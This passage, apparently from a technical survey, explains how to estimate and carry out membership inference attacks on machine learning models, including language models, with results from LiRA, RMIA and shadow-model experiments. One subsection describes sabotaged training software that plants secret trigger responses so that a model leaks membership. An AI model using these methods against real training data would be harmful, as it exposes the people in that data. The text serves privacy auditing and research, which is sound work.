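The other way is to split the samples and use a trained classifier, which is a more flexible rule than a set of bins. The classifier learns to tell member outputs from non-member outputs on some of the retrained models, and its true positive rate minus its false positive rate on the rest is an unbiased estimate of a lower bound on the optimal advantage. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* analyses such an estimate for pairs of normal distributions in d dimensions. Its error bound is a power of d · ln(N)/N, where N is the number of samples, so the number needed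 grows roughly in proportion to d and not exponentially. That guarantee depends on a classifier suited to normal distributions. For other outputs, the lower bound still holds, but a weak classifier can give an estimate near 0 for a model that a better attacker could exploit.

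## How is the advantage estimated when a model cannot be retrained thousands of times?

Comparing histograms takes thousands of training runs for each record. That is practical for a regression on 100 records but not for most neural networks, and few researchers can afford to train a large language model even once. Those who study such models therefore reuse the same shadow models for many records, reduce the output to a single score, and rely on assumptions in place of the missing runs.

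### Four approximations to the likelihood ratio

A classifier gives a probability to the true label, and a language model gives one to a piece of text. Call this probability the model's *confidence* in the record. The usual loss is minus its logarithm. Under the exponential formula of Sablayrolles and colleagues, with T = 1, the likelihood ratio for a record z is

(target model's confidence in z) / (average confidence in z of models trained without it).

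The simplest estimator, the attack of Yeom and colleagues, keeps the numerator and drops the denominator. It answers "member" whenever a record's loss is below a single cut-off used for all records. It needs no shadow models, but it assumes that all records are equally hard for a model that has not trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* reports results for an image classifier, where this assumption fails. The attack was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, because many of the others were easy even for a model that had not trained on them. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack was much better at ruling out membership than at establishing it.

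Ye and colleagues set a separate loss cut-off for each record z. They train reference models without z and place the cut-off so that a chosen share α of those models has a lower loss on z. The corresponding score is the share of reference models that are less confident in z than the target model is. This score compares the target model only with P0, the non-member distribution, so using it in place of the likelihood ratio assumes that an output unusually good for a non-member is typical of a member. With N reference models, the smallest α this method can target is 1/N.

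LiRA, the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimates both distributions. It rescales each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because confidences cluster near 0 and 1 while the rescaled values are roughly normal. It fits one normal curve to the shadow models trained with z and another to those trained without it. The score is the ratio of the two fitted densities at the target model's value. Each record requires only two means and two variances, instead of the hundreds of bin heights in a pair of histograms. An offline version uses less compute because it trains no models on z, and it only measures how far the target model's value lies in the upper tail of the non-member curve.

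*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) returns to the ratio of confidences, dividing the target model's confidence in z by the average confidence of reference models. Half of the reference models are trained with z and half without it. The offline version uses only models trained without z and corrects their average upward. The attack then divides the ratio for z by the same ratio for a random record from the population. The score, called RMIA, is the share of random records for which the result is at least γ, a constant of 1 or more. Anything that raises the target model's confidence in every record by the same factor, such as longer training than the reference models received, cancels out.

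The scores can disagree about which record is more suspicious. Suppose the rescaled confidence has standard deviation 1, with these means:

- For a hard record, the mean is 0.4 without training on it and 1.4 with. The target model's confidence is 0.90.
- For an easy record, the mean is 3.5 without and 3.7 with. The target model's confidence is 0.98.

| Score | Hard record | Easy record |
|---|---|---|
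| Minus the loss | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Share of reference models with less confidence | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Ratio of fitted normal densities | 3.7 | 1.06 |
| Confidence divided by average non-member confidence | 1.5 | 1.03 |

Only the loss ranks the easy record higher. The other three scores rank the hard record higher but differ on how strong the evidence is. Because no confidence exceeds 1, the ratio of confidences is at most 1 divided by the average confidence, or about 1.7 for the hard record. If training moves the model's confidence in a record more than the exponential formula predicts, this ratio is useful for ranking records but understates the odds of membership.

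### How well the approximations do

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* ran several of these attacks on the same models, using 256 shadow models. Each shadow model was trained on a random half of the data, so that every record was in the training sets of 128 of them and absent from the other 128. The same 256 models were used for all records. An image classifier took six minutes to train, so the whole set took about a day of computing. Histograms with 150 bins would be useless with only 128 models on each side, because the false advantage could reach about 0.6.

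The advantages below follow from the published accuracies on balanced tests. The image datasets have 10 and 100 classes, and the text model is a small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia sentences.

| Attack | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on the loss (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Cut-off midway between the two means for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
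| Cut-off from non-member models (Ye and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of fitted normal curves (LiRA) | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

On text, all of the advantage came from using a separate cut-off for each record, and the normal curves added nothing. On images, the normal curves gave the largest advantage, while the midpoint cut-offs did worse than a single cut-off. An auditor who tried only the loss on the text model would have concluded that the model leaked nothing.

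LiRA gained little from training more than 64 shadow models. Below 64, it did better with one variance shared by all records than with a separate variance for each, because a few values give a poor estimate of variance. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that, with a single reference model, RMIA's area under the ROC curve was at least 25% higher than LiRA's on the 100-class image dataset. With many shadow models, the two attacks perform similarly, according to *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025).

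Lassila and colleagues explain part of this. They prove that BASE, their own estimate of the ratio of confidences, ranks records in the same order as RMIA does for one value of γ. Since BASE does not compare z with random records, it needs far fewer queries to the models. It matched RMIA when some shadow models had trained on the target records and beat it when none had.

### What a shared pool does to the estimate

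Shadow models seldom train on fresh data. The usual design takes a fixed pool of records and gives each model a random half of it. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this makes the models too similar to one another. If each training set has N records from a pool of N₊, the variance of the output due to the choice of data shrinks by a factor of about

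1 − N/N₊.

With halves, the variance is halved. The member and non-member curves keep their means but become narrower, so they overlap less. Suppose the two curves are normal with equal spread and their means are half a standard deviation apart, so the true advantage is 0.20. After the variance is halved, the same gap between the means is 0.71 of the new standard deviation, and the estimated advantage rises to 0.28.

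Jälkö and colleagues propose dividing the variances by this factor. That overcorrects if much of the variation comes from randomness in training, such as the order of the records, which the pool doesn't affect. So they also describe a version that estimates the two sources of variance separately, by training shadow models on different fractions of the pool.

They call the inflation a bias, which it is for the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, where the attacker knows only the population. But the uncorrected figure also describes the advantage of an attacker who knows that the training set is a random half of a particular pool. Extra knowledge of this kind cannot lower the average advantage. A company whose customer list has leaked may care more about this attacker.

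### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores

The empirical advantage in papers such as *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* is the largest gap over all cut-offs, so the same scores both choose the cut-off and measure how good it is. This biases the result upwards, as with the plug-in estimate from histograms. The bias is easy to work out when membership has no effect. With M member scores and M non-member scores and no ties, the expected largest gap is about

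(√(πM) − 1) / (2M).

| Scores of each kind, M | Expected gap when the true advantage is 0 |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 25,000 | 0.006 |

The bias is therefore negligible for an attack that applies one cut-off to tens of thousands of records, but not for an attack on a single record. An auditor with 256 shadow models has 128 scores from models trained with the record and 128 from models trained without it, so a record that leaks nothing will have an estimated advantage of about 0.07. As with histograms, sample splitting removes this error, but averaging over many records does not.

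A shared cut-off makes the false positive rate differ between records, which Jälkö and colleagues show can distort comparisons at very low false positive rates. It does not distort the advantage if each record appears equally often as a member and a non-member, because the gap between the pooled true and false positive rates at any cut-off is then exactly the average of the gaps for the individual records.

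Researchers tune other attack parameters besides the cut-off. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an "audit mode", in which the evaluator sets an attack's parameters using the true membership labels, from an "attack mode", in which the evaluator must get them from shadow models. They found that the ranking of attacks depends heavily on the mode and on the measure of success. Two published advantages are therefore comparable only if the researchers tuned their attacks in the same way.

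### Estimators that train no shadow models

Several methods try to estimate the difficulty of each record without training copies of the target model. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) fits a single regression on records known to be non-members. The regression uses a record's features to predict the range of scores that the target model would give it as a non-member, and the attacker compares the actual score with that range. This avoids training many models but assumes that difficulty is predictable from the features.

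Dorseuil and colleagues extend their results on linear regression to neural networks, whose last layer is usually linear. They estimate how much the loss on z would rise if the developer removed z from the training set. One version of the estimate is

gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the curvature of the total training loss. Restricted to the last layer, it has a simple formula and costs almost nothing to compute from one trained model. In their tests it identified the records most exposed to LiRA better than the loss or the size of the gradient did.

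This score ranks records but does not estimate the advantage, which also depends on how much the loss varies between training runs. That variation cannot be measured from one trained model. Two records with the same expected rise in loss can have quite different advantages if the loss is stable for only one of them. Computing H also requires the training data, so the score is a tool for the developer.

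Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, keep LiRA's non-member curve but estimate it from the target model alone. They run that model on many images similar to the target image, whereas LiRA runs many models on the target image itself. The similar images come from held-out data or an image generator. They fit a normal curve to the model's rescaled confidences on these neighbours and check how far into the upper tail the target image's rescaled confidence lies.

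The method assumes that confidence varies smoothly between similar images. The neighbours must be close enough to the target to be about as hard, but not so close that training on the target also raises the model's confidence in them. The spread of the curve reflects differences between images, whereas the spread in LiRA reflects differences between training runs.

Rita and colleagues tested the idea on 500 images across 64 models, with each image in the training sets of half the models. Their attacks clearly beat an earlier method that also uses a single model, and closed much of the gap to attacks that use reference models. However, the test favoured their attacks in two ways. They gave all 500 images wrong labels, which makes memorisation easier to detect than for ordinary records. For generated neighbours, they also reported the best of 36 settings of the image generator, which someone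 without the membership labels could not have identified.

### Evidence from language models

For years, most tests on language models treated documents published before a model's training cut-off as members and later ones as non-members. Attacks have reached areas under the ROC curve of about 0.8 on such tests. But documents from different periods differ in topic and style, and on several of these benchmarks a classifier that never queried the model did better than the attacks. When members and non-members came from the same distribution, most attacks barely beat guessing. It remained unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little.

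*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. For each attack, Hayes and colleagues drew random halves of a fixed pool, trained 128 reference models on them, and ran LiRA on the loss. They also tried RMIA and found it less effective in this setting.

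If the ROC curve is concave, the reported area A under it gives a range for the advantage. The advantage is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, which lies between 1 − √(2(1 − A)) and 2A − 1.

| Parameters | Area under the ROC curve | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| 85 million | 0.699 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| 302 million | 0.689 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
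| 489 million | 0.547 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| 604 million | 0.654 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

Each of these models was trained for one pass over its data, and the amount of data grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Repeating the data made membership easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters had an area of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Over ten passes, the area for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

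Strong attacks therefore detect membership in pretrained language models, and earlier attacks did poorly partly because they were weak. But results for individual documents were unstable. The probability that LiRA would correctly identify a given member varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 0.14, and for many documents this probability was close to one half.

The figures probably overstate the advantage of an attacker who knows only the population, because the training sets were halves of one pool. If all the variation came from the choice of data, Jälkö and colleagues' correction would lower an area of 0.699 to about 0.64. The true correction is smaller if the order of the data and other training randomness matter too.

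*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used a different design that needs only one new training run. The experiment used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, their order and several of the resulting models. The researchers repeated the model's mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens (word fragments) with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the training chunks with documents of their own. These documents came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The published model, which was not trained on either document at this stage, served as the reference.

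The score was the new model's average log-likelihood per token minus the reference model's. This is the logarithm of the ratio of confidences, averaged over tokens, but it uses a single reference model instead of an average over many. The thousands of coin flips replace retraining because each document serves as a separate trial within the same run. The result is an average over documents for one trained model, and does not measure the risk to any particular document.

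In the main analysis, of 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never seen, this score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.767, or an advantage between 0.32 and 0.53 if the curve is concave. No real attacker would have such a good reference model. With a published model trained on the same data in a different order as the reference, the score kept 92% of the excess over 0.5, for an area of about 0.75. Scores that used no reference model stayed within 0.07 of 0.5. Methods that an outsider can run with few resources therefore missed most of the detectable signal.

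In the same experiment, scientific papers outside the training data gained 0.042 in log-likelihood per token over the reference model because the new model had trained on other papers. Papers in the training data gained only 0.023 more than their matched partners outside it. A comparison with other records matters because treating any gain as a sign of membership would have flagged many non-members. Combining documents strengthens the evidence, and 13 matched pairs were enough to detect, with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level, that a collection had been part of training.

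Neither experiment used a model with many more than a billion parameters, so neither measures the advantage for today's largest models. Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents near the end of training, in a stage of about 24,000 updates. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage, so a document seen once during the far longer pretraining stage may leave less of a trace.

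### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Each of these methods produces a rule for when to answer "member", and no rule has an advantage above the total variation distance between P1 and P0. A rule can fall below that limit because the score discards part of the output, because the fitted curves have the wrong shape, or because the attacker has too little data to estimate them. Even LiRA improved when it queried an image classifier with shifted and mirrored copies of each image, so the confidence from a single query did not contain all the available evidence.

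For the same reason, a strong attack's result does not limit what other attacks could achieve. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can reach, which is reasonable for attacks that use the same information less well but doesn't cover attacks of a different kind. The areas under their ROC curves hardly rose between 128 and 256 reference models, but this shows only that more reference models of this sort would have improved this attack little.

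An upper bound on the advantage has to come from the distributions themselves. Researchers at King's College London derive one from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, they assume that a classifier's probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities, so the bound is reliable only to the extent that this assumption is accurate.

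Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, prove that the shortage of data can be severe. In their setting, someone releases the average of n records with d features each, drawn from a normal distribution, and adds noise. The size of the noise relative to the natural spread of the features is ρ. An attacker who knows the population exactly can detect members once d is at least of the order of

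n + n²ρ².

When n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, an attacker who must learn about the population from reference records needs at least about 91,000 of them, up to a constant factor, however large d is. Shadow models trained on halves of a shared pool use only 2,000 records.

Detecting a member is difficult because the attacker has to rescale the data by the covariance matrix, which describes the correlations between features, and estimating that matrix takes a lot of data. An attacker who already knows the matrix needs only the smaller of n and 1/ρ² records, or about 11 in the example. With too few records, no attack can guarantee even an advantage of 0.02, with a true positive rate of 0.51 and a false positive rate of 0.49.

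Training more shadow models would not make current attacks match the optimal one. Haghifam and colleagues point out that these attacks compute a score that does not depend on the population, and use reference data only to set the cut-off. A few models are enough to set it, so such an attack does about as well with a number of reference records proportional to n as with unlimited data. Attacks whose scores used knowledge of the population could do much better, so existing audits may understate the risk.

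The theorem applies to averages of normally distributed data, not to neural networks. It rules out attacks that work for every such population and every noisy average of a given accuracy. It does not give a single procedure that resists every attacker who has little data, and Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

How much the gap matters depends on which attacker the audit is meant to describe. In Yeom and colleagues' experiment, the attacker has full knowledge of the population, so a low estimate from shadow models may be far below the optimal advantage. The same estimate may be about right for an outsider who has no more data than the auditor. For web text or public images, though, an outsider can easily collect many times more records than the developer trained on.

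## Do overfitting and model size determine the advantage?

A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new ones. The usual measure is the *generalisation gap*, the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records. A gap guarantees that some attack has an advantage, but the advantage can be large even when the gap is zero. Model size has no fixed effect on the advantage, which also depends on the amount of data and how long training lasts.

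### Why a gap guarantees an advantage

Yeom and colleagues proved the guarantee, their Theorem 2, with a simple attack. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and a constant B. The attacker computes the loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B.

The advantage equals the probability of answering "non-member" to a non-member, minus the probability of giving the same answer to a member. Each probability is an average of loss/B, so

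advantage = (average loss on non-members)/B − (average loss on members)/B = gap/B.

The optimal advantage is therefore at least gap/B for every attacker who can compute the loss. The random answers simplify the proof but are not necessary. The attack is equivalent to drawing a cut-off at random between 0 and B and answering "non-member" when the loss is above it, so at least one fixed cut-off has at least as large an advantage.

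Suppose a classifier's loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Then B = 1, the attacker answers "member" exactly when the model gets the label right, and the attacker's advantage is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, trained a network on Purchase100, a standard data set of shopping records. Its accuracy was 97.8% on training records and 87.5% on new ones, which guarantees an advantage of about 0.10, and the measured advantage was 0.139. The measured advantage also exceeded the accuracy gap in all eight versions they trained with defences such as regularisation and early stopping.

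The inequality also limits overfitting. If the optimal advantage is 0.05, the accuracy gap cannot exceed 5 percentage points. The inequality gives no upper bound on the advantage, although *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* describes Yeom and colleagues' result as an upper bound on the advantage of a cut-off attack.

The guarantee also requires a bounded loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so a few badly predicted records can create a large gap. If training lowers the loss from 100 to 0 on 1% of records and changes nothing else, the gap is 1 but the optimal advantage is 0.01.

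Yeom and colleagues also tested how overfitting relates to the advantage in image classifiers. Their attacker made one query and answered "member" when the loss was below the average training loss. The precision and recall they report imply advantages of about 0.02 on handwritten digits, 0.55 on photographs in 10 classes and 0.85 on photographs in 100 classes. The networks overfitted least on the digits and most on the photographs in 100 classes.

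### A tampered training program can leak without overfitting

Theorem 4 of Yeom and colleagues concerns sabotaged training software, such as a malicious library or cloud service. The software and the attacker share a secret. The software trains the model as usual, but also makes it respond in a prearranged way to certain unusual inputs, which depend on the secret and the training records. The attacker can then check whether the model gives the response tied to a particular person's record.

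On ordinary inputs the model behaves almost as it would have without the sabotage, so the generalisation gap hardly changes. The attacker's advantage is nevertheless 1 minus two small terms: the probability that a fresh draw is already in the training set, and the probability that the model gives the prearranged response by chance. The proof assumes a bounded loss, a finite set of possible records and features that determine the response.

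Yeom and colleagues also built such a program for image classifiers. The sabotage reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. With large enough networks, the advantage was at least 0.98, whether the accuracy gap was below 0.02, as on the digits, or above 0.8, as on the 100-class photographs. Smaller networks could not store the extra information.

So overfitting is sufficient for an advantage but not necessary, and no upper bound based on the gap alone can hold for every training algorithm. The theorem does not establish how much an honestly trained model leaks without overfitting. It also relies on an attacker who queries inputs other than the target record, whereas the gap depends only on the loss on ordinary records.

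### Equal average losses can hide different distributions

Even without sabotage, the optimal advantage can be large when there is no gap, because it compares two whole distributions and the gap compares only their averages. For example, suppose the loss can only be 0, 1 or 2.

| Loss | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Members and non-members both have an average loss of 1, so the gap is 0 and the attack that answers "non-member" with probability loss/B has no advantage. An attacker who answers "member" only when the loss is exactly 1 has an advantage of 0.8, which equals the total variation distance. The best one-sided cut-off has an advantage of 0.4. This pattern would arise if training on a record made the model's prediction for it steadier but no better on average.

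In ordinary regression, the advantage can also be near 1 when the gap is small. Aubinais and colleagues consider a developer who trains until the average training loss falls below a chosen level. They prove that the optimal advantage tends to 1 as that level tends to 0, if the response is continuous and the features do not fully determine it. A model that fits its training responses almost exactly will almost never predict a new record's response as closely.

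For example, suppose the errors on new records are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and every training error is within 0.001 of zero. The gap in mean squared error between new and training records is only about 0.01. An attacker who labels a record a member when its error is within 0.001 of zero identifies every member and mislabels fewer than 1% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.99. In a simulation by Aubinais and colleagues, a neural network learned a noisy sine curve. After 2,500 training steps, the loss was below one millionth on every training record and on almost no new ones.

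This result holds for the optimal adversary because the simple attack already comes close to the maximum advantage. It does not extend to classifiers, which can predict the label of a new record with almost no loss.

### Does a larger model leak more?

In the least-squares model with more features than records, adding features eventually raises the advantage. Tan and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens in neural networks by varying each network's width, the number of units in its layers, while keeping the rest of the design the same.

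| Data set | Task | Network | Records per training set | Shadow models | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | Sort shoppers into 100 types | Two layers | 10,000 of 180,000 | 50 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort photographs into 10 classes | ResNet18 | 25,000 of 50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Multi30K | Translate English into German | Transformer | 14,500 of 29,001 | 15 | 15 |

The attack compared each record's loss with a cut-off. Tan and colleagues used shadow models to choose a separate cut-off for each record on CIFAR-10 and Multi30K, and a single cut-off for all records on Purchase100. They then tested the attack on separate target models, so choosing the cut-off did not inflate the result, but using random halves of CIFAR-10 and Multi30K probably inflated it.

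When training stopped at the point of best validation accuracy, wider networks generally had a lower test error and a higher advantage. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore usually choose a wider network, which leaks more membership information.

Longer training also raised the advantage at every width, even after the test error had levelled off. The test error depends only on which label the model ranks first, but further training still lowers the loss. The loss falls faster on training records than on new ones, so the two loss distributions keep moving apart.

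The comparison between widths reverses if the developer also chooses when to stop training. When Tan and colleagues trained each network until the attack reached the same advantage, the wider networks needed fewer passes over the data and had lower test error. When they stopped each network at the same test error, the attack had a lower advantage against the wider ones. They suggest that wide networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they memorise individual records.

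The two findings are compatible because they compare networks at different stopping points. Larger networks leak more if the developer trains each for best accuracy, but can leak less if the developer stops training early enough. This reduction in leakage appeared only at sufficiently low validation errors. To achieve it, a developer would also have to measure the advantage during training, which means training shadow models for every candidate width.

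For neural networks, all of this evidence comes from a loss cut-off, so it is unknown how widths rank under the optimal attack. Tan and colleagues studied the optimal single-query adversary in simpler models. For support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, they estimated its advantage from histograms of at least 20,000 trials and found that it rose with the number of parameters. They did not regularise the larger machines, so these experiments show only the effect of increasing size without regularisation.

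For logistic regression, where the advantage can be calculated from the paper's formula, models with more features again had lower test error at equal advantage once the ridge penalty was strong enough. The penalty has to grow with the number of features, because under any fixed penalty the advantage tends to 1 as features are added.

### The amount of data matters as much as the number of parameters

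Studies of language models can seem to disagree about the effect of model size because some hold the training data fixed while others increase it along with the model. Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend when the data grew in proportion to the number of parameters. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), another version of the same study, also reports an experiment that fixed the data at about 8 million examples and trained each model for one pass over them. In that experiment, the attack succeeded more often with every increase in model size. The researchers repeated each size with 16 random seeds and trained 128 reference models each time.

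In these experiments, the success of the attack on a model with 140 million parameters did not fall steadily as the training set grew from 50,000 to 10 million examples. By contrast, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that membership inference became harder as the data grew and eventually failed for the average record. However, that study used a standard attack based on the loss. Such attacks can miss leakage, as one did with the small GPT-2 model, so this failure is weak evidence about the optimal adversary.

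Aubinais and colleagues prove an upper limit that does not depend on the model at all. Suppose a record can take only a limited number of values, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. For any training procedure that depends only on which records are in the training set and not on their order,

optimal advantage ≤ (1/(2√n)) · the sum of √(p_k(1 − p_k)) over all possible values.

With 100 equally likely values and 10,000 training records, the limit is about 0.05. It holds even for a procedure that publishes its entire training set, because so many people share each value that a fresh draw almost certainly matches a record in the set. The limit is useless for detailed records. With a million equally likely values and the same 10,000 records, the formula gives 5, which is no constraint because the advantage never exceeds 1.

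### How well does the gap predict leakage in practice?

In most experiments, models with a larger accuracy gap leak more. Chen and colleagues found this trend for most of the attacks they compared. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) tested the relationship most closely in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. They used LiRA to attack more than 1,000 ResNet-18 image classifiers, all trained on the same images but with different training methods. Attack success rose clearly with the gap, but differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same gap.

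They measured success by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, not by the advantage. The table gives some of their results, where augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Mirrored images | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
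| Cropped images | 95.8% | 84.3% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| All augmentations together | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% |
| No augmentation, stopped very early | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |

Mirroring produced a larger gap than no augmentation, but the attack identified less than a quarter as many members. Rahmani and colleagues also followed one model through training. Between two late checkpoints, the gap grew only from 21.3 to 23.2 points, while the attack's true positive rate rose from 4.6% to 18.3%.

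The true positive rate at a low false positive rate cannot stand in for the advantage. On the model whose training stopped very early, the attack did no better than guessing at a false positive rate of 0.1%, yet the accuracy gap of 8.5 points guarantees an advantage of at least about 0.085. Combining all the augmentations cut the true positive rate by a factor of about 100, but lowered the guaranteed advantage only from 0.235 to 0.058.

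LiRA did worse when Rahmani and colleagues told the attacker how the developer trained the model and trained the shadow models the same way. They conclude that combined augmentations protect a model even from an attacker with this knowledge. But an optimal attacker can ignore knowledge that doesn't help, so the drop shows that LiRA used the information poorly. A better attack might find more leakage in these models.

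Rahmani and colleagues also disagree with *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which reported that models with similar accuracy gaps could differ a hundredfold in vulnerability and that more accurate models were more vulnerable. They found that the accuracy gap predicted vulnerability much better than test accuracy did. They suspect that the models in the earlier study had trained on different images, some easier to attack than others. But in their own data too, among models with equal gaps, the more accurate ones tended to leak more.

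*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) found that the true negative rate of a simple loss attack predicted LiRA's success better than the accuracy gap did, across models with gaps from near zero to more than 50 points. The true negative rate is the share of non-members that the attack correctly rules out. Measuring it requires no shadow models, and it is sensitive to the shapes of the two loss distributions as well as their averages.

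### Changes that move the gap and the advantage apart

Some training methods raise the advantage with little change in the accuracy gap. Khalil and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give the true label slightly less than full confidence. On Purchase100, the accuracy gap rose only from 10.2 to 10.6 points, but the measured advantage rose from 0.139 to 0.164. They used only simple attacks based on the loss or the model's uncertainty, so the measured advantages are lower bounds on the optimal ones.

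Better predictions on new records do not ensure a lower advantage either. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low under small changes, often improves accuracy on new records. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* compares it with ordinary training, using 256 models trained on random halves of each data set. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation raised test accuracy from 92.3% to 93.1% and LiRA's advantage from 0.28 to 0.33. Both also rose on three other data sets.

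The proposed explanation is that the method makes predictions on unseen records less variable, which narrows the non-member distribution and makes members stand out more. The paper proves that this effect raises the advantage in linear models that fit their training data exactly, but for neural networks the evidence is only that several attacks did better.

The gap is least informative for graph neural networks, whose prediction for a record also depends on the records linked to it. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* tested three types of network on two citation graphs and a graph of Wikipedia articles. It kept the trained models fixed and varied whether the attacker's query included the original links within the training and test sets, all the links in the graph, or no links.

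Removing the links often left the gap as large as before or larger, but lowered the advantage. Supplying all the links sharply lowered the advantage for two of the three network types on two graphs. On the third graph, PubMed, it lowered one network's gap but left the advantage about the same or higher when the training records were chosen by following links outwards from a few starting points.

The attack was a small neural network that took the model's prediction and loss as input and learned from the true membership of 10% to 80% of the records. The results therefore describe one attack under three kinds of query, not the optimal adversary. An attacker who can choose which links to supply can pick the most revealing query, so a low advantage without links protects people only if attackers cannot supply links.

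## Does a small advantage mean that people in the data are safe?

A small optimal advantage limits how many members an attacker can identify, but the attacker may still identify a few of them with certainty. The advantage against a minority group can also be large even when the average over everyone is small. Even with a large advantage, most of the attacker's accusations can be wrong if few of the candidates are members.

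### Two models with an advantage of 0.01

Suppose that an attacker with access to model A can tell with certainty whether each person in a certain 1% of people is in the training set, but learns nothing about anyone else. Against model B, the attacker learns a little about everyone and answers "member" for 50.5% of members and 49.5% of non-members. The advantage is 0.01 in both cases.

If each model was trained on data from 100,000 people, the attacker on model A can name about 1,000 of them without making a mistake. The attacker on model B can't name anyone with confidence, because an accusation is right only 50.5% of the time even when half of the candidates are members.

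*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* uses a similar example, with 0.1% of users exposed, to argue against judging privacy by an average. Reporting the true and false positive rates instead of their difference would not solve the problem. If the attacker on model A flips a coin for the other 99% of people, the rates are also 50.5% and 49.5%. The difference between the models shows only when the attacker has to keep the false positive rate low. At a limit of 0.1%, the attacker on model A still finds about 1.1% of the members. If model B's output has only two possible values, the attacker on model B finds about 0.1%, hardly more than by guessing.

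The advantage does put a ceiling on this kind of exposure. The optimal advantage is the largest possible gap between the two rates, so for every attack

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + optimal advantage.

If the optimal attack has an advantage of 0.01, no attack can find more than 1.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A small advantage measured with a weak attack does not guarantee this limit.

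### The true positive rate at a low false positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends reporting the share of members that an attack finds when its false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One reason is that the advantage gives missed members and false positives equal weight, whereas an attacker may care much more about false positives. For example, someone using membership inference to find memorised training data among a model's outputs loses little by missing some, but each false positive makes the results less useful.

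The choice of measure can change which of two attacks looks stronger. An attack that applies a single cut-off to the loss has an advantage of about 0.2 against an image classifier, but it finds no members at a false positive rate of 0.1% and does no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. An attack by Long and colleagues has an advantage of only 0.07 but finds more members at low false positive rates. The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness as the advantage, because more than half of it comes from false positive rates above 50%, where no attacker would want to operate.

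The low-rate measure can also miss leakage. Suppose a model's output has two values, and members get the more suspicious one 60% of the time and non-members 10% of the time. The advantage is 0.5, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attacker finds only 0.6% of members. By this measure the model leaks less than model A, whose advantage is 0.01. A developer who reported only the low-rate figure would overlook substantial evidence about every person in the data.

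The measure also doesn't account for attacks that show someone was not in the training data. If a model was trained on people who passed a security check, absence from that data may be the sensitive fact.

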